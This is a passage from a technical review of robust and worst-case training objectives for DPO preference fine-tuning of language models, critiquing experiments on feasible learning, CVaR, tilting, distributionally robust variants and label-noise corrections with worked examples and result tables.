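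Adapter training also shows this kind of variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeated runs differed only in the seed, which set the adapters' starting values and the order of the data. Benchmark scores varied between runs by roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. The maximum loss should vary more than a benchmark score because it depends on a single pair. Hounie and colleagues later reported held-out CVaR, with its spread, for their own experiments with per-example limits, and that would have been a better measure here too.

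Weaker training might produce the same result, which is a more serious problem. Before training, every pair has a loss of 0.693, lower than every maximum in the experiment. Average-loss training then lowers the average while the loss on some pairs rises. A run that stopped early could therefore have a higher average and a lower maximum than the full run, and a loss distribution that crosses the full run's, without any limit on individual losses.

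A rough calculation shows that a general loss of confidence could explain Llama's results. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs whose margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 1.45. The average loss is then 0.395 and the largest is typically about 3.4, similar to the average-loss run. Shrinking every margin by 22% raises the average to 0.415 and lowers the maximum to about 2.7, close to RFL's 0.424 and 2.693. The distribution is invented, but it matches the published figures closely enough that we can't rule out this explanation.

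Zephyr's training losses are harder to explain this way. Its margins would have to shrink by 68% for the largest training loss to fall from 3.354 to 1.368. Under a normal distribution fitted to the same two training figures, that would raise the average loss from 0.27 to about 0.47, but with RFL it rose only to 0.32. This is the experiment's best evidence that the multipliers acted specifically on the worst pairs. Comparing RFL on held-out pairs with average-loss runs stopped at the same average loss would test this directly.

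The settings also matter, but the paper does not give the limit $\epsilon$ or the slack coefficient $\alpha$ for DPO. The front page of Ramirez and colleagues' code repository lists commands for the other tasks, including the limits, and refers readers to a separate directory for the DPO code. Without DPO results at other settings, we cannot tell whether a looser limit would have kept most of the reduction with a smaller trade-off.

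Ramirez and colleagues evaluated only the losses and did not have either model write responses, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the fine-tuned models' worst outputs improved.

### What the test pairs were

The number and source of the held-out pairs are also unclear. In Argilla's tutorial *Clean an existing preference dataset*, the cleaned Orca dataset has 12,859 pairs and a single training split. Ramirez and colleagues give 12,859 as the size of their training set. Either that number includes the held-out pairs, or the held-out pairs came from somewhere else, or the training and held-out sets overlap.

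The maximum losses on the test set cannot serve as estimates of the worst loss in deployment unless the size of the test set is known. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes such an estimate by using measurements on an evaluation set to forecast the chance that the worst of $n$ new queries will exceed a chosen level of risk.

The high-loss tail may consist largely of pairs in which the usually weaker model gave the better answer, though this is a guess because Ramirez and colleagues did not examine those pairs. Intel's original dataset labelled the OpenAI model's response as the better one in every pair. Argilla used GPT-4 Turbo to score both responses, then swapped the labels on about 2,000 pairs and left them unchanged on about 4,000 ties. In the full dataset, the OpenAI model's response is therefore still labelled as better in roughly 84% of pairs.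 A language model that learns this pattern would tend to get a high loss on the swapped pairs, even though their labels are the corrected ones.

Ramirez and colleagues may also have used fewer pairs than they state. Argilla recommends dropping ties, pairs whose better response scored below 8, and pairs whose prompts appear in the training set of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. This leaves 5,922 pairs, close to the 6,000 prompts in their paper's description of the data. If they applied the filter, they trained on less than half the stated number of pairs, and none were ties.

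For Zephyr, the test pairs were probably not truly held out. Its model card, Stability AI's *StableLM Zephyr 3B*, lists the original Intel pairs among the data for an earlier round of DPO. If the test pairs came from the cleaned version, the model had probably seen the same prompts and responses before, sometimes with the opposite label. Its losses still started at 0.693, as they do in any DPO run, whether or not the model has seen the data.

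### Images and ages

The image experiments include repeated runs and a range of settings, and their results are less favourable. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class.

| Method | Limit $\epsilon$ | Test accuracy | Average test loss | Maximum test loss |
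|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | none | 93.2% | 0.298 | 12.8 ± 0.4 |
| Feasible learning | 0 | 92.7% | 0.331 | 15.5 ± 0.6 |
| RFL, $\alpha = 1$ | 0 | 92.7% | 0.337 | 16.2 ± 1.5 |
| RFL, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 0 | 92.8% | 0.309 | 7.2 ± 0.2 |
| RFL, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 0.51 | 92.5% | 0.646 | 5.3 ± 0.2 |

Plain feasible learning raised the largest test loss by 21%, to the equivalent of giving the correct class a probability of about two in ten million. RFL with $\alpha = 0.001$ cut the maximum by 44% while raising the average by only 4%. With the looser limit of 0.51, the same $\alpha$ cut the maximum further but more than doubled the average loss. It had little effect on accuracy.

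$\alpha$ made such a difference because each visit shrinks a multiplier by a fraction equal to the step size divided by $\alpha$. The step size for CIFAR-10 was 0.0001, so with $\alpha = 1$ the decay was 0.01% per visit. Over 200 passes this barely changes a multiplier, and RFL behaved much like plain feasible learning. With $\alpha = 0.001$ the decay was 10% per visit. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that smaller values of $\alpha$ send more multipliers to zero and so reduce the pressure to overfit, which can produce confident errors on unusual or mislabelled images.

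Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, may also have contributed. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps the multipliers small, which shrinks the gradient of the losses. Because the strength of the weight decay was fixed, it then had more influence relative to the losses, and it restrains confidence with or without a limit on each loss. This could not have happened in the DPO runs, which had no weight decay.

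Plain feasible learning failed on CIFAR-10 but may still work in DPO, because Ramirez and colleagues expect it to lower the maximum loss mainly when a model cannot drive every training loss to zero. The image classifier could nearly do so, but the language models clearly did not. The strong effect of $\alpha$ makes its absence from the DPO results more troubling. Values of $\alpha$ also do not transfer between tasks. At the DPO step size of 0.1, $\alpha$ would have to be 1 to produce the same 10% decay.

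On the task of estimating age from photographs, the limit's effect on the worst test error was mostly within the noise. The errors below are squared and in standardised units, so an error of 11 means the estimate was off by 3.3 standard deviations of age.

| Method | Limit $\epsilon$ | Average test error | Maximum test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | none | 0.417 | 11.1 ± 1.2 |
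| Feasible learning | 0 | 0.474 | 12.4 ± 0.5 |
| Feasible learning | 0.02 | 0.399 | 15.1 ± 1.0 |
| RFL, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.02 | 0.387 | 9.7 ± 1.0 |
| RFL, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 0 | 0.379 | 11.4 ± 0.5 |
| RFL, $\alpha = 0.0001$ | 0 | 0.368 | 10.8 ± 0.9 |

Here RFL lowered the average error more consistently than the maximum error, the reverse of the DPO result. The lowest maximum, 9.7, is 13% below that of average-loss training, but the spreads overlap. It is also the best result from ten combinations of $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ compared on the test set itself, which makes the chosen setting look better than it would on new data.

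In their appendix, Ramirez and colleagues report that average-loss training gave slightly better curves on CIFAR-10, in both training and testing, and that the test curves overlapped on the age task. DPO was the only one of the three tasks where the limit clearly improved the held-out curves in the tail. These results contradict the main text's statement that the tail improved "across all tasks".

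The age results also weaken the case for keeping the multipliers instead of training directly on the squared excess over the limit. The multiplier step size in that task was 0.001, so with $\alpha = 0.001$ each update erased the old multiplier and left only the current excess times a constant. This gives the same gradient direction as the squared form, so the two should have behaved almost identically. Yet with a limit of zero, the average test error was 0.379 for RFL and 0.565 for the squared form. The gap may come from the lower learning rate used for the squared form rather than from the multipliers.

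## Giving more weight to the pairs with the highest losses

Feasible learning gives no lasting weight to a pair whose loss is within the limit. Other methods set no limit and minimise a weighted average in which high-loss pairs count for more, recomputing the weights as the model changes. Researchers have tried several of these methods in DPO, mostly to test whether a model performs well on new prompts or under different preferences, but they have rarely measured the worst held-out losses.

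### How each objective distributes the weight

Most of these methods are forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the average loss under the least favourable distribution in a set around the training data. If the set contains only reweightings of the $n$ training pairs, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \in Q} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell_i(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_i$ are non-negative and add up to one, and $Q$ is the set of weightings allowed. If $Q$ contains only equal weights, this is average-loss training. If $Q$ contains every weighting, the worst one puts all the weight on the pair with the highest loss, so training minimises the maximum loss. For CVaR, no pair's weight may exceed $1/(\alpha n)$, where $\alpha$ is the tail fraction. With ten pairs and a tail of one fifth, the two worst pairs get half the weight each.

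Exponential tilting reaches a similar result with a formula that has no inner maximisation:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t\ell_i}\right).$$

Its gradient weights each pair in proportion to $e^{t\ell_i}$. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) proposed the formula as a training objective and connected it to older uses of tilting in importance sampling and the theory of rare events. The value approaches the average loss as $t$ approaches zero and the maximum loss as $t$ goes to infinity, as *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) explains. (A negative $t$ favours low-loss pairs instead.)

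The table shows the results of applying these objectives to the ten-pair example, where the loss is 0.2 on eight pairs, 0.9 on the ninth and 3.5 on the worst. It also includes a total-variation set, explained below. The last column is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, a standard measure of how many equally weighted pairs would give an equally noisy average.

| Objective | Eight easy pairs | Ninth pair | Worst pair | Value | Effective number of pairs |
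|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.60 | 10 |
| Total variation, radius 0.2 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 1.26 | 6.9 |
| CVaR of the worst fifth | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.20 | 2 |
| Tilting, $t = 1$ | 22% | 5% | 73% | 1.51 | 1.8 |
| Maximum loss | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.50 | 1 |

A pair's influence on the gradient is its weight here times its DPO weight, $1 - e^{-\ell}$. With CVaR, the worst pair's share of the total comes to 62%, and it would rise only to 63% if the loss were 35 instead of 3.5. CVaR therefore excludes the easy pairs but keeps the DPO ceiling among those that remain. Tilting removes the ceiling. At $t = 1$, the product is

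$$e^{\ell}\left(1 - e^{-\ell}\right) = e^{\ell} - 1 = e^{-m},$$

which grows without limit as the margin $m$ falls. The worst pair's share is then 91%, compared with 32% in average-loss training. The ninth pair's share drops from 20% to 4%, although its loss is also above the starting value of 0.693.

CVaR training also resembles feasible learning with a linear penalty on slack, because both minimise the total excess above a threshold. The threshold is fixed in feasible learning, but in CVaR it moves with the losses so that the chosen fraction of pairs always stays above it. CVaR training therefore keeps optimising the losses on those pairs even when every loss is already low.

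Positive tilting has a theoretical weakness when losses are heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because the expected value of $e^{t\ell}$ is infinite for every positive $t$. DPO losses have a finite maximum, so this expected value is finite, but an estimate of the tilted loss can still depend almost entirely on the largest loss in the sample. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for unbounded losses only when the tilt is negative, where $e^{t\ell}$ cannot exceed one.

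### Sets based on Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein distance

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) developed two versions of DPO that differ in how they measure distance from the training data. Solving the exact optimization problems for a language model takes too much computation, so they used approximations for training.

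KLDPO allows every distribution within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the data. The worst distribution in that set gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$ for some temperature $\tau$, so KLDPO is exponential tilting with $t = 1/\tau$. In the exact problem, the radius of the set determines the temperature. A tilt of 1 in the ten-pair example corresponds to a radius of 1.14, and a radius of $\log 10$, or 2.30, would put all the weight on one pair. The practical algorithm fixes the temperature instead, so the radius varies during training. It is zero at the start, when every loss is 0.693 and the weights are equal, and it grows as the losses spread out.

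Xu and colleagues report temperatures from 0.005 to 0.1, equivalent to tilts from 10 to 200, which are extreme on the scale of DPO losses. At $\tau = 0.1$, the worst of the ten pairs would have about $2 \times 10^{11}$ times the weight of the ninth. At $\tau = 0.005$, a pair whose loss is only 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight. KLDPO is close to maximum-loss training at these settings, and when it computes the weights batch by batch, each step depends mostly on the worst pair in the batch.

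WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability from place to place. Here the worst distribution may contain altered pairs, not just the original ones with new weights. For small sets and large samples, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i \;+\; \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert \nabla_{z}\ell_i \right\rVert^2},$$

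where $\rho$ is the radius and $\nabla_z \ell_i$ measures how fast a pair's loss changes when the pair itself changes. The extra term therefore penalises sensitivity rather than high losses. By the chain rule, $\lVert\nabla_z \ell_i\rVert$ is the pair's DPO weight times the sensitivity of its margin. If all ten margins in the example were equally sensitive, raising the worst loss from 3.5 to 35 would increase the penalty by only 2%. WDPO belongs to the DRO family but does little to single out the tail.

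For models whose log-probabilities depend on fixed features, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in both methods' estimated parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many pairs, whereas DPO needs only four times as many. They leave open whether a better proof would close the gap. The bound for KLDPO also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

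In the first experiment, GPT-2, a small older language model, was trained on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO's performance fell sharply as the test preferences moved away from the training preferences, while both robust versions stayed stable. In a second experiment, Llama 3.2 1B was trained on a mixture of two quality scores, and both robust versions scored higher than DPO on five individual scores, three of which were not used in training.

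The third experiment used prompts from HelpSteer2. For each prompt, the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and worst of ten responses to form the pair. The table gives scores on a public leaderboard of six general tasks, including a set of competition mathematics problems and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Model | Method | IFEval | Mathematics | Mean of six tasks |
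|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO, two passes | 48% | 8% | 28% |
| | KLDPO, $\tau = 0.05$ | 56% | 8% | 29% |
| | WDPO, $\rho = 0.01$ | 52% | 9% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 55% | 8% | 33% |
| | KLDPO, $\tau = 0.005$ | 74% | 19% | 39% |
| | WDPO, $\rho = 0.005$ | 62% | 6% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 62% | 3% | 37% |
| | KLDPO, $\tau = 0.01$ | 75% | 22% | 42% |

KLDPO's large gains on the two larger models are measured against a suspiciously weak DPO baseline. With ordinary DPO, the 8B model scored lower in mathematics than the 1B model did. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same 8B model with ordinary DPO on different data and got 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% in mathematics, close to the KLDPO scores. Much of the gain therefore probably came from avoiding damage that this particular DPO run did to the model. KLDPO may have changed the model less because it learns mainly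 from one pair per batch.

All three experiments measure performance under a change of preferences or task. Xu and colleagues do not report the maximum loss, CVaR or the distribution of losses on held-out pairs, so the results cannot show whether either method shortened the tail.

### Total variation

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, used total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in weight. A radius of $\rho$ lets a fraction $\rho$ of the weight move from some pairs to others. The worst choice takes it from the pairs with the lowest losses and gives it all to the pair with the highest, so the robust loss is

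$$\rho \cdot \text{maximum loss} + (1-\rho)\cdot \text{CVaR}_{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$ in the ten-pair example, the worst pair gains 20 percentage points of weight, the easy pairs together lose 20, and the ninth pair keeps its 10%. The loss is $0.2 \times 3.5 + 0.8 \times 0.70 = 1.26$.

Computing the weights over a whole dataset would require a fresh loss for every pair at each step, so Mandal and colleagues compute them separately for each batch, then take a gradient step with those weights. This makes the method much milder than the formula suggests. They report using eight pairs per device. If each device computes its own weights, no pair can have more than eight times its usual weight, and any radius of at least 0.875 means training only on the worst pair of the eight. A random batch of eight has only an 8% chance of containing a pair from the worst 1% of the dataset, so most steps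 would train on a moderately hard pair. Their convergence proof accounts for this difference between batch and dataset, but its bound on the difference shrinks only as $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ with batch size $n$, so it is weak for a batch of eight.

They trained Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B for one pass over 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. The next table shows the share of pairs that the models ordered correctly on the Unified-Feedback test set and on two unfamiliar sets, HHH Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT Bench (conversations).

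| Radius $\rho$ | Gemma: Unified-Feedback | Gemma: HHH | Gemma: MT Bench | Mistral: Unified-Feedback | Mistral: HHH | Mistral: MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% | 69.5% | 75.5% | 67.7% |
| 0.2 | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 78.7% | 69.4% |
| 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% | 71.5% | 80.6% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% | 73.1% |
| 1.0 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 69.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |

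Accuracy rose on familiar as well as unfamiliar data, which is unexpected because protecting against the worst case should reduce average performance somewhat. Short training may explain this. A reward model built on Gemma reached 76.5% on the same test set after two passes over the same pairs, so ordinary DPO had stopped well short of what the base model could learn. Giving more weight to the harder pairs in each batch would then speed up learning overall. If training had already converged, the same weighting might reduce average accuracy.

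Large radii also made training unreliable in the related experiments on reward models. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons in chat, safety and reasoning, Gemma reward models averaged 72.3% with ordinary training and 72.9% at a radius of 0.2. At a radius of 1, they averaged 46.4% over five runs, with a standard error of 8.7 points. A separate table lists a single run at that radius that scored 73.4%, so some runs probably worked while others failed.

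DPO models trained on only 20,000 pairs improved on RewardBench from 50.3% to 57.0% at a radius of 1. Most of the gain came from a set of mathematics comparisons, where accuracy rose from 13.2%, far worse than guessing, to 52.1%, about equal to guessing. The model therefore lost a systematic error without becoming good at the task. As with KLDPO, none of these results measure the tail of the loss.

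### The worst-off group

Worst-case weighting can also apply to groups of pairs, such as those from one country or on one topic. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the highest group average:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $N_g$ is the number of pairs in group $g$. They also add the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can learn different answers for different groups.

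Training alternates between updating the group weights $\alpha_g$ and updating the model. After drawing a pair from group $g$, the algorithm multiplies the group's weight by $\exp(\eta N \ell / N_g)$, where $N$ is the total number of pairs and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. It then takes a gradient step on the pair, scaled by $N\alpha_g/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups being drawn less often. Because each update multiplies the previous weight, the weights reflect accumulated losses, much as the multipliers in feasible learning do. But the algorithm has no threshold below which a group's loss stops adding to its weight.

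Averaging losses within groups protects individual pairs less. Suppose the ten pairs form two groups of five, with the worst pair in one group and the ninth in the other. The group averages are 0.86 and 0.34. The objective puts all its weight on the group with the higher average, so the worst pair and the four easy pairs in its group each get 20% of the weight instead of 10%.

On survey data about global opinions, Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller differences in loss between groups than with non-robust training. They concede that the objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they describe a compromise between worst-group and average performance. Some groups also have high losses that training cannot remove. If the members of a group split 60 to 40 on every question, the lowest possible average loss is 0.67,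 compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90 to 10. Even a perfectly fitted model would appear to treat the divided group worse, and the algorithm would keep increasing that group's weight.

Jian and Yang's method, also called TPO, includes this kind of group weighting in a set with three levels:

- The proportions of the groups may change by up to a set total variation distance.
- Each prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, may move a short distance. One gradient step finds a direction that raises the loss.
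- Each label may be wrong with a probability of up to $\rho_S$.

The third level has an exact solution. Reversing a label turns the margin $m$ into $-m$, which raises the loss by exactly $m$. The worst case therefore adds the allowed probability times the margin whenever the margin is positive:

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \rho_S \max(0, m).$$

For $\rho_S$ below one half, this loss is smallest at a margin of $\log\big((1-\rho_S)/\rho_S\big)$. At $\rho_S = 0.1$ the best margin is 2.2, the same as for judges who agree nine times out of ten. The penalty doesn't directly affect misordered pairs, but it reduces the gradient of each easy pair in the ten-pair example from 0.18 to 0.08, which raises the worst pair's share of the total from 32% to 44%.

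To test the method, Jian and Yang generated short texts from a dataset of emotional social media posts, scored them for fear and anger, and sorted the pairs into six groups by embedding similarity. They then made four shifted sets by changing the group proportions, replacing words in prompts with synonyms, switching the preference from fear towards anger, or doing all three. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pairs and mean accuracy over the four shifted sets.

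| Model | Test pairs | Average: DPO | Average: TPO | Worst group: DPO | Worst group: TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Ordinary | 86.9% | 87.0% | 77.8% | 85.1% |
| | Shifted | 82.6% | 85.2% | 76.9% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary | 78.6% | 79.7% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| | Shifted | 76.1% | 80.0% | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 88.8% | 90.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| | Shifted | 87.6% | 88.7% | 83.2% | 83.7% |
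| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 85.2% | 90.6% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| | Shifted | 84.0% | 89.2% | 81.6% | 86.3% |

TPO improved both average and worst-group results, but its group weighting seems to have contributed little. Group weighting is the only part of TPO that gives more weight to high losses, and it was the least useful part in these tests. Used alone, it is equivalent to the method of Ramesh and colleagues. When the group proportions changed, group weighting alone gave the smallest Qwen model a worst-group accuracy of 76.8%, against 76.2% for DPO, a difference well within the variation between seeds. For Llama 3.2 1B, both scored 83.4%. Moving the prompt embeddings without group weighting raised the Qwen figure to 80.4%. Group weighting might do better with real groups of people than with clusters of similar text.

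The same experiments also test WDPO independently, with mixed results. On ordinary test pairs, its worst-group accuracy was 6 points higher than DPO's for the smallest Qwen model and 2 points lower for Llama 3.2 1B. Tuning may have helped TPO, which has five adjustable settings and 640 combinations in the published search ranges. However, Jian and Yang tried to give the other methods comparable ranges.

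On the general leaderboard, TPO raised the 8B Llama model's IFEval score from 75.4% to 79.6% at its best setting and changed the other five scores by about a point or less. Worst-group accuracy is closer to a worst-case measure than a leaderboard average is, but a group can have high accuracy even when a few of its pairs have extreme losses.

### When a model can fit all its training data

If a model has almost no loss on any training pair, its average loss, CVaR, tilted loss and maximum loss are all close to zero. The model is therefore nearly optimal for every objective in this section, and choosing one objective over another may have no effect on held-out pairs.

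Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* for group DRO, which Ramesh and colleagues later adapted to DPO. Each of their three datasets has a misleading pattern with rare exceptions. In Waterbirds, most photographs of waterbirds have a water background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether two sentences contradict each other, and pairs containing words such as "never" are usually contradictions. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group for average-loss training and for group DRO.

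| Dataset | Standard training | Strong penalty on large parameters | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% / 76.9% | 21.3% / 84.6% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% / 41.1% | 37.8% / 86.7% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% / 66.4% | not helpful | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Under the standard setup, average-loss training and group DRO both fitted at least 99% of the training examples even in the worst group, and group DRO had little or no advantage on CelebA and MultiNLI. It gained 17 points on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the lack of improvement as general. The advantage became large once a penalty or early stopping prevented a perfect fit. The same restrictions did not improve average-loss training on the worst group, and usually made it much worse. A model that cannot fit every example will make some errors, and the objective determines where they fall.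 Group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower on the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_g}$ to each group's training loss to give small groups extra weight.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that overparameterized models end up close to the average-loss solution under a wide class of reweighting methods, including variants of DRO. This happens in a linear model with squared loss because every gradient step is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, whatever the weights. Only one point reachable by such steps fits all the data exactly, so every weighting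 that reaches a perfect fit leads to the same model.

The logistic loss has no finite minimum, but its shape produces a similar effect. For large positive margins the DPO loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Giving a pair ten times the weight turns this into $10e^{-m} = e^{-(m-2.3)}$, so the pair needs a margin 2.3 higher to reach the same loss. As margins grow during long training, this fixed difference matters less. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations of this failure in neural networks all used losses with such exponential tails. If the loss fell as $1/m$ instead, a pair with ten times the weight would need a margin ten times as large, and this ratio would stay the same as margins grew. Zhai and colleagues likewise suggest that new loss functions might succeed where reweighting fails.

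How far this applies to DPO depends on the length of training and the number of trainable parameters. The language models that Ramirez and colleagues trained with small adapters were still far from a perfect fit after 20 passes, and DPO runs of one or two passes already resemble early stopping. The objective can therefore affect the result of such runs, but it may stop mattering when someone trains all of a large model's parameters for many passes on a small dataset.

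Early stopping can also lower the maximum loss by itself, as noted for the experiment by Ramirez and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues avoided a similar problem by applying the same restriction to both methods. None of the DPO experiments in this section compared the tails of held-out losses at matched average losses.

### Few examples, some of them wrong

Concentrating weight on the tail leaves fewer examples to learn from. In a batch of 64 pairs, the worst 5% is about three pairs, so CVaR training computes each step from about three gradients and discards the rest. Batch estimates of CVaR are also too low on average, because a batch usually lacks the worst pairs in the dataset. Keeping a running estimate of the CVaR threshold removes this bias. For a fixed threshold, the objective is an average of how far each pair's loss exceeds the threshold, which a random batch estimates without bias.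 The steps remain noisy, since most pairs in a batch fall below the threshold and contribute nothing.

Group methods have the same difficulty when a group is small. Jian and Yang's bound on the error in TPO's parameters shrinks as $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, so collecting more pairs for the other groups would not improve the bound. The smallest group in their training data has 3% of the pairs.

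Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because a model that has learned the general pattern gives mislabelled pairs high losses. Suppose 5% of pairs are mislabelled and all of them are in the worst fifth. CVaR training on the worst fifth puts 25% of its weight on mislabelled pairs, and training on the worst 5% could put all of its weight on them. Deng and colleagues found that training only on the pairs with the most negative margins did great harm. CVaR training would select many of the same pairs at first, but it would update the selection as their losses changed.

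One response is to restrict the set of distributions the model is trained to handle. Sagawa and colleagues use groups defined by prior knowledge, because they warn that a very general set can make a model prepare for implausible distributions. A wrong label in a group of 1,000 pairs can have at most a thousandth of the weight, however high its loss, whereas tilting could give it almost all of the weight. Groups offer less protection when the errors are concentrated in one group. If a careless annotator labelled most of a group's pairs, the group's average loss would stay high and its weight would keep growing.

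## Giving less weight to pairs that may be mislabelled

Several variants of DPO treat an extreme loss on a pair as a sign that the pair is mislabelled, and reduce its influence on training. This is the opposite of worst-case weighting. It protects the model from errors in the data, but it can also stop the model from learning hard pairs that are correctly labelled.

### Tilting towards low losses

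Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". It replaces the average loss with

$$-\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\right),$$

where $\beta'$ is a positive setting separate from DPO's $\beta$. The gradient weights each pair in proportion to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$, which is exponential tilting with a negative tilt of $-1/\beta'$. With $\beta' = 1$ in the ten-pair example, the eight easy pairs get 94% of the weight, the ninth gets 6% and the worst gets 0.4%. A very large $\beta'$ gives average-loss training, and a very small one leaves only the pairs that the model already fits best.

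The default is $\beta' = 1$. Training then maximises the average probability that the model assigns to the labels, since $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability of a single label. This is equivalent to minimising the mean absolute error, one of the losses that Mohri and Zhong compared. A badly misordered pair has almost no influence under this loss.

The Dr. DPO formula picks the reweighting of pairs with the lowest loss, although Wu and colleagues say that it optimises against the worst case. In their example, two pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0. With $\beta' = 0.1$, nearly all the weight goes to the pair with the lower loss, and the average loss falls from 0.55 to 0.1. The KL-robust method of Xu and colleagues would move weight towards the pair with the higher loss.

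Both methods can be called robust, but they guard against different problems. KL-robust DPO takes the training labels as correct and prepares for users whose preferences differ from those in the data, while Dr. DPO assumes that some of the labels are wrong. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses between candidate responses with the expression $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}]$, where $R$ is a rater's satisfaction. This is easy to confuse with the Dr. DPO objective because it has the same form. Both give most weight to the lowest values, but these belong to the least satisfied raters in DARC and to the best-fitted pairs, which have the lowest loss, in Dr. DPO.

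To test Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues reversed randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF and trained Pythia-2.8B on the data. With 40% of labels reversed, Dr. DPO ordered 58.8% of test pairs correctly and ordinary DPO 55.2%. With none reversed, the figures were 66.2% and 63.6%. They also had GPT-4 compare the models' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. With 40% of labels reversed, Dr. DPO won 61.7% of these comparisons and DPO 49.0%. With none reversed, they won 56.7% and 54.4%. Oddly, reversing labels raised Dr. DPO's win rate by 5 points while lowering its accuracy by 7. Wrong labels cannot have taught the model more about people's preferences, so the win rate must depend partly on something else or vary a good deal between runs.

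*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) independently compared Dr. DPO with ordinary DPO on data without added errors, using three models and seven benchmarks, and found no benefit. The 21 win rates average 49.8%, where 50% would be a draw.

### Correcting for a known share of wrong labels

Two simpler methods assume that annotators' labels are reversed at random with the same probability $\varepsilon$ on every pair. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analysed both. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is a form of label smoothing. It mixes the loss on the given label with the loss on the opposite one:

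$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the second term instead:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This corrected loss, averaged over random label reversals, equals the DPO loss on the true label. For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the margin in favour of the true label is 2, so the ordinary loss is 0.127. The corrected loss is −0.123 if the label in the data is right and 2.377 if it is wrong. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.127 again.

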